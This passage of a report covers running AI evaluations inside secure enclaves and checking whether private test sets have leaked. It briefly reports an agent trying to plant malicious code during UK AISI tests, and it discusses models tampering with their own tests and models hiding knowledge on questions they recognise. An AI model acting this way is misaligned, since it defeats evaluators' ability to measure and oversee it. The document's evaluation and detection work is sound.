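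Each processor in such a cluster needs its own attestation, and the machines have to encrypt the data they send each other. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential computing did not yet support several graphics processors at once. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of H100s and the newer B200s as their next milestone. Neither account shows the technique working on the models that governments most want to test.

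Larger clusters also create new ways for information to leak. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of a model's design. An operator watching the network might also learn roughly how long each answer was. The length would reveal little about a mathematics problem, but it could show which questions a model refused, because refusals are usually short.

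The developer may also have built its software for hardware other than the enclave's. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* says that Google trained the model on its own TPU processors, but the trial ran on Nvidia's. A developer may therefore need to adapt its software to the enclave. The evaluator should then check, perhaps with public questions, that the adapted model gives the same answers as the original.

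### Tests that need tools

An enclave suits a test in which a model reads a question and writes an answer. Agents, which take actions such as searching the web or running programs, are harder to test this way. A live web search would send part of a private question out of the enclave, which the list of permitted operations is meant to prevent.

The evaluator can instead put the tools inside the enclave. A laboratory test might include a stored collection of scientific papers, and a cyberattack test might include a simulated company network. The evaluator could also load an open-weight model there to grade the answers. Each addition takes up memory and gives both sides more code to review. A stored collection is also less realistic than the web.

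The restriction makes testing safer, because an agent in a properly closed enclave could attack only what the evaluator had put inside. The agent that tried to plant malicious code during UK AISI's tests, by contrast, had internet access.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also detect a model that tampers with its own test. If the model changed its weights, its testing software or the barriers around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But they describe each layer being measured as it loads. To catch a change made during a test, the enclave would have to keep measuring after startup, which the 2026 trial did not demonstrate.

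### What the developer can no longer see

A developer that can't read the evaluator's prompts loses the logs it would normally search for signs of misuse. It also can't tell whether the evaluator is asking the agreed questions or trying to copy the model's abilities by collecting large numbers of answers.

The approval step replaces some of this monitoring. The developer reviews the evaluator's program before it runs and can insist on limits to the number of prompts and the length of the answers. A customer with an API key can send new prompts at any time. The enclave runs only what both sides have approved and then shuts down, so someone who stole the evaluator's password could not keep using the model unnoticed.

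Reviewing a program reveals less when the prompts are secret. The developer could place a safety classifier inside the enclave and have it report only a broad category of misuse, much as OpenAI proposes for its business customers. In a dangerous-capability test, however, the classifier would flag most of the questions, and the developer would learn little except the subject of the test. The evaluator would also have to make sure that the classifier did not block answers, unless the test was also meant to measure the safeguards.

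For the virology test, OpenAI's remaining concern would be that the institute might use the model for something other than the 150 questions. The approved program could count the prompts and include the number in its signed result. The institute could also commit to its questions in advance, as in Rajore and colleagues' auditing scheme, and let a biologist with a security clearance inspect a sample. OpenAI would then have evidence that the institute had asked what it said it would, without receiving any of the questions.

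## Checking whether a private test has leaked

Few evaluators can use an enclave yet, so most still send their questions to developers' APIs and look for signs of a leak afterwards. They can compare a model's scores on questions its developer may have seen with its scores on questions the developer can't have seen. They can also look for traces of the test in the model's output. A large difference in scores can show that something is wrong. Most checks miss modest leaks, though, so a small difference rarely shows that the test is clean.

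| Check | What it can reveal | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Readable against held-out questions | An advantage on questions the developer could read | Enough held-out questions, preferably chosen at random |
| Public against semi-private sets | Tuning to the public set, or slow exposure of the semi-private one | Two sets with a known difference in difficulty |
| Old against fresh questions | Gains limited to questions from earlier tests | New questions that match the old ones |
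| Original against reworded questions | Memorised wording | Rewordings that keep the meaning and difficulty |
| Marker strings and watermarks | A copy of the test in the training data | A mark added before the first test |
| Statistical tests for memorised text | Unusual familiarity with the test | Often the probabilities that the model gives to words |
| Knowledge missing from the prompt | Familiarity with the test's format or content | The model's written reasoning |

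### Readable and held-out questions

Suppose a developer can read 250 of a test's 300 questions. Its model answers 40% of those correctly but only 30% of the 50 held-out ones. The gap of 10 points looks suspicious, but both scores depend partly on luck. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.4 × 0.6/250 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 points.

The gap is therefore only 1.4 times its standard error. A model with no advantage would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 24 points, so the result proves little.

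Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 held-out questions. Even with unlimited readable questions, the standard error would be about 6.5 points. An evaluator who wants to detect leaks should therefore hold out much more than a sixth of the test.

The power of a check is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For true scores of 40% and 30%, the number of questions needed in each part is about

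(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)/0.10² ≈ 350.

That makes 700 questions in all. With 250 readable and 50 held-out questions, the check would miss a true gap of 10 points about seven times in ten. The gap would have to be about 20 points for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Epoch AI's comparisons on FrontierMath's Tier 4 were even weaker because they relied on 20 held-out problems.

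A statistically significant gap might only mean that the held-out questions are harder, so the evaluator should also run both parts on models whose developers had no access to the test, and subtract those models' gap. If such a model scores 30% on the held-out questions and 37% on the others, difficulty explains about 7 of the 10 points and leaves 3 unexplained. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the remaining gap is about 6.9 points, so the evaluator can't distinguish 3 points from zero.

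Averaging the results of several comparison models makes the estimate more precise. These models should be about as capable as the suspect model, because a much weaker one might fail nearly everything and show no gap. They must also be uncontaminated by the test, which is hard to confirm if the evaluator has already sent it to their developers' APIs.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show why the subtraction matters. They gave a small open model extra training on text that included 200 questions from a public reading test, and held back another 200. They did this five times, each time with a matching clean run that left the questions out. After training on the answers alone, the model showed a detectable gap between the two sets of questions, but the clean runs showed a similar gap, so it was not evidence of a leak.

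### ARC Prize's public and semi-private sets

When ARC Prize Foundation verifies a program submitted by an outsider, it compares the program's scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. It accepts a new score only if the two are close enough, allowing for any difference in difficulty between the sets.

| Version | Easier set | Permitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
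| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither, or only slightly | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

A program that scored 80% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 65% on the semi-private ones would fail, most likely because its author had tuned it to the public puzzles.

The 3-point range for ARC-AGI-2 is strict for a test of this size. If a program solves half the puzzles and its mistakes fall at random, the gap between its scores on two sets of 120 has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Even a program that had not been tuned to one of the sets would then fail more often than it passed. Matching the sets carefully should reduce this variation, but a narrow failure is still weak evidence of tuning. The foundation also reads the program's code, which can provide better evidence.

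The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time, because a shrinking gap can be a sign of a leak. Developers can train on the public puzzles, which may inflate a model's public score, but the semi-private score should stay lower because those puzzles are kept secret. For example, if models had long scored 8 points higher on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and one developer's next model did equally well on both sets, the semi-private puzzles might have leaked.

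A gap can also narrow without a leak if a model reasons well enough that it no longer benefits from having trained on the public puzzles. The best recent models score near 100%, which leaves little room for a gap, so the check provides almost no evidence about them.

How a leak changes the gap between public and semi-private scores also depends on which set is easier. The foundation describes a narrowing gap as a possible sign of exposure without distinguishing between versions, but this fits ARC-AGI-1 best. In ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private score should already be higher, so a leak would widen the gap. In ARC-AGI-2, a leak would push the semi-private score above the public one. An evaluator should therefore record which score is higher and by how much.

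### Fresh and reworded questions

An evaluator can also compare a model's scores on the old questions with its scores on questions that no developer has received. If a new model does much better on the old questions, its developer may have trained on them. The best questions for this comparison are held back at random from the original batch, as an evaluator could do with a reserve set like MLCommons', because questions written two years later may be harder or depend on newer facts.

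If the only fresh questions were written after the first test, the evaluator can give both the old and fresh sets to a model from before that test. Suppose this older model scores 40% on each set, while the new model scores 60% on the old questions and 50% on the fresh ones. The two sets were equally hard for the older model, so the new model's extra 10 points on the old questions need another explanation. That explanation could still be luck, and the sample sizes from the earlier example apply here too.

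Like the comparison with held-out questions, this one fails if the developer has trained the model on similar questions but not on the test, because both scores then rise. It also uses up the fresh questions, so the evaluator needs another set for the next check.

Rewording old questions takes less work, but two experiments gave conflicting results on whether it reveals a leak. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models did about as badly as models that saw none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. The same number of copies helped larger models more.

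These gains disappeared when the researchers changed either the problems' wording or their numbers. The models solved almost none of the altered problems, however many copies of the originals they had seen, because they had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found that training on a test's answers raised scores even when the tasks were reworded. Each of the 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and nothing in the task showed which was correct. A model could do better than guessing only if its training had linked the task's identifier to the answer. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Every task was therefore exposed to one version and new to the other, which removed any difference in difficulty between exposed and new tasks.

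Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised the score by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a chance level of 25%. The average gain was 6.3 points on the original tasks, 6.3 on reworded tasks and about 4 on restructured tasks. The sizes of these gains are a poor guide to the effect of a real leak, because they depend on how strongly the extra training affected the models. But the gain on reworded tasks shows that rewording a question doesn't always remove the advantage.

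The two results are compatible, because Schaeffer and colleagues' models had memorised long solutions as text, while Singh's had learned one short fact that still applied after rewording. A capable model that has read a solution may also remember its main idea and use it on a reworded problem. A sharp drop in score on reworded questions is therefore good evidence of memorisation, provided the rewording hasn't made them harder, but a model whose score doesn't drop may still have seen the originals.

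Where the API allows it, an evaluator could also test for memorised solutions by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the scores of their most contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models that had seen 10 or fewer copies of the test. One unlikely word was enough to stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. However, a leading model that has memorised an answer might also be able to work it out, and its score would then stay high.

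### Signs of memorised text

The most direct evidence that a model was trained on a test is the model reproducing it from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts a question as leaked only if the model writes out the whole question and its reference answer, along with any options or context, without being given them in the prompt. By this strict standard, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% of HumanEval's programming problems and Hy3-preview-Base leaked 6.7%. The researchers turned off the settings that end an answer, which customers of a closed model usually can't do.

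Balloccu and colleagues point out that some closed models also have filters that stop them from repeating long passages of their training data. They add that asking a model to recite a test detects only extreme memorisation. Training on the test can make a comparison between models unfair even without memorisation that extreme.

Statistical tests look for weaker traces. A membership inference test estimates whether a text was in a model's training data, for example by measuring how well the model predicts it. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) tries one such method on StarCoder, an open programming model whose training data contained 108 problems from a public test. The method found 65–69% of them. But it would rank a leaked problem as more suspicious than one with no known leak only 62–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the problems with no known leak may have leaked too,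 so the method could be somewhat better than this suggests.

Weak evidence about single questions can add up over a whole test, but only if the test is long enough. Shihab and colleagues give a rough formula for the smallest leaked share α that a check can detect with 80% power:

α ≈ 2.486/(e√m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e measures how well the method separates seen questions from unseen ones. It is the difference between the method's average results on the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of its results on the unseen group. With e = 0.5, a check on the virology institute's 150 questions would reliably detect a leak only if the developer had trained on at least about 41% of them. With 600 questions, the threshold falls to about 20%.

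Even these figures may be too optimistic. The formula assumes a large sample, and it failed in all nine cases in which Shihab and colleagues tested it properly. Simulating the planned test gave safer estimates. They also cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues, in which leak checks were right in only 201 of 335 cases. An evaluator who reports "no evidence of contamination" should therefore say how large a leak the check could have detected.

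An evaluator can make leaks easier to detect by marking the test in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes canary strings, unique random strings that the evaluator puts in the questions. If a model can later complete a long string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a copy of the test. The evaluator could also put a different string in each developer's copy to identify which one leaked.

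The absence of the string proves much less. A developer's data-cleaning software might delete the string but keep the question, or the string might appear too rarely in the training data for the model to memorize it. Including the string in a prompt also lets the developer, and perhaps the model, recognize that the prompt belongs to a test, which is a serious drawback if the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves with ordinary customers.

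A watermark uses the wording of the questions as the mark. For each of its 150 questions, the virology institute could write two equivalent versions, send one chosen by coin toss, and keep the other. It could later measure which version is more predictable to the developer's next model. For a model trained on neither, the sent version would be more predictable about 75 times, and more than about 87 would be hard to explain by chance. The coin toss rules out a systematic difference between the two groups of wordings. However, the institute would need the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a prompt, which many closed APIs don't provide, and running the check would send the unused versions to the developer.

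A model's written reasoning can also reveal knowledge that it didn't get from the prompt. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colours when reasoning about puzzles written as numbers. Even if the model had picked at random from ARC's ten colours, it would have had only a 1 in 90 chance of matching two of them to the right numbers.

This kind of evidence identifies a leaked private set only if the knowledge appears nowhere else, and ARC's colours are public. An evaluator could instead invent a detail, such as the name of a fictional laboratory, and use it in several private questions. If a model later mentioned that laboratory unprompted, it almost certainly didn't learn the name from a public source. The check depends on seeing the model's reasoning, which many developers hide or summarise.

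### What access to Chatbot Arena was worth

Experiments with deliberate leaks don't show what developers gain from access in practice. The best evidence on that comes from Chatbot Arena, where users write the prompts and vote on the answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of its head-to-head contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

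Chatbot Arena sends its users' prompts to the developers' APIs, so a developer that hosts its own model can collect every prompt the model receives. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because some recur, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

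To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

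| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly responded that this doesn't show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge. Some of the gain may also be real progress at answering the kinds of questions users ask. But the experiment shows that training on similar questions can greatly raise a model's score without improving the model more generally.

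The researchers also studied what developers gain from testing several versions in private and publishing only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in private shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper's estimates of the gain are inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 versions in the summary but about 50 points for 20 in the main text, although more versions should produce a larger gain.

Arena replies that these figures come from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. Its own simulation gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find the better version, and that new votes soon correct the score of a version that scored higher only by luck.

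A trial on the real leaderboard shows how much luck can affect a model's early ranking. The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly says these scores aren't meaningfully different because their margins of error overlap, but a developer that could publish only the higher one would still have gained four places, at least until more votes came in. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

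Arena's defence is reasonable for a leaderboard that collects new votes every day, but much less so for a private test set, where the questions stay the same and nothing corrects a lucky score. Separately, the software developer Simon Willison says Arena's first reply did not address the incentive to test dozens of models and hide the poor results. Arena has since promised that if a developer tests more than 10 models at once, it will label the released model's score "provisional" until that model has 2,000 new votes.

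### Leaks through APIs and through public data

A suspicious result doesn't show how the test reached the model. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) distinguishes between tests that developers collect from the web and tests they receive through their own APIs. The two routes need different remedies. Better contracts or an enclave can stop a leak through an API, but they don't stop a contributor from posting the questions online.

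Leaks through public data are much better documented than leaks through a developer's API. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. If a private question appears on the web, several developers may collect it, and their models may all improve. If it leaks through one developer's API, that developer's models should improve first. An evaluator could search the web for a copy, but should enter only a short, harmless phrase.

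Recording which developer received which questions makes this comparison stronger. Suppose the virology institute sends a random half of its test to OpenAI and the other half to Anthropic. A year later, it gives the whole test to both companies' new models. Each half has been exposed to one company and is new to the other, as in Singh's experiment with two versions of a model. If OpenAI's model does unusually well on OpenAI's half and Anthropic's model doesn't, a leak through OpenAI's API is more likely than a leak on the web. The institute can do this only once, because both companies will then have received every question.

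The evaluator also has to rule out leaks during the test. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats these leaks separately from leaks into training. A model with web access might look up the answer, or a mistake in the testing program might put the answer in the prompt. Rerunning the test without web access and reading the full prompts can reveal both problems. The paper also warns that an opportunity to find the answers is not evidence that a model used it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that keeping a test set private closes only one of five routes to contamination.

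There appears to be no documented case of a developer training a model on a private test set received through an evaluator's API calls. In a partly similar case, Cohere kept prompts that Chatbot Arena had sent to its API, and its researchers analysed 197,217 of those conversations for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. This shows that a developer can store and study an evaluator's traffic. But the prompts came from the public, the Arena shares some of its data with developers anyway, and the researchers published what they had done.

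Balloccu and colleagues surveyed 212 relevant papers and found that in 90 of them, researchers had given test data to ChatGPT through its website, some with the correct answers. The survey did not count data sent through the API. They also cite Aiyappa and colleagues, who found that after updates, ChatGPT did better on tests it had previously received. The updates might have improved the model generally, so this does not prove that it was trained on the tests.

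The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. Developers rarely let outsiders search their training data, and the checks available to evaluators would miss many leaks. An employee who discovered an accidental leak would also have little reason to publicise it.

A small accidental leak may not change a score much, because it would add few copies of the test to the training data. For the largest model in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of the training data. An evaluator who runs a test every month leaves at most 12 copies a year in a developer's logs, and a leading model is trained on vastly more data than the model in the experiment. But larger models gain more from each copy, and a developer that used the logs in a later, smaller stage of training would give them far more weight than ordinary web text.

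Evaluators who can measure the probability a model assigns to the reference solutions may notice a leak before it changes the score. In the same experiment, a single copy made the reference solutions noticeably more predictable to the models, even though the models still couldn't solve the problems.

### Checks for dangerous-capability tests

For a test of hazardous knowledge, the evaluator should look for unusually low scores as well as high ones, because the developer may have trained its model or its filter to refuse the questions. The evaluator can compare how the model responds to the original questions, reworded versions and new questions of equal difficulty.

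| Original questions | Reworded questions | Fresh questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Answered | Answered | The model or filter has learned to refuse these exact questions |
| Refused | Refused | Answered | It recognises the content of these questions but not the wider danger |
| Refused | Refused | Refused | A general safeguard, with no sign of a leak |
| Answered wrongly | Answered correctly | Answered correctly | A narrow attempt to remove knowledge, or a model that hides it on questions it recognises |

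Suppose the virology institute had held back a random 75 of its 150 questions before the first test. A later model answers 30% of the exposed questions correctly and 50% of the held-back ones. The 20-point gap has a standard error of about 7.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A patch that lowered the score on the exposed questions by only 10 points would probably go unnoticed.

The institute should count refusals, filter blocks and wrong answers separately, because two effects of a leak can cancel out. If training taught the model the answers to 15 questions it would have got wrong, and made it refuse 15 it would have got right, the total score would not change, but the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions would both rise. Running the test again with the developer's filter off would show whether the new refusals came from the model or the filter.

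Rewording can give a misleading result here because the new version may sound less alarming than the original, and a model that has never seen either might refuse one and answer the other. This could explain some of the apparent compliance in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. The institute should give both versions to models from developers that have never received the test, and have a biologist confirm that the two versions ask for the same thing.

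A lower score on old questions can also have an innocent cause. Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on practice problems made their heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the solutions they had memorised. A model whose earlier version benefited from a leak might likewise do worse on those questions after an ordinary update. This forgetting should not make the model refuse more often, so a lower score with many new refusals is more suspicious than a lower score alone.

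Fresh questions show most clearly whether a test has leaked, but they also expose new hazardous text. The institute could begin with rewordings, which reveal little that the developer doesn't already have, and send fresh questions only if the results suggest a leak.
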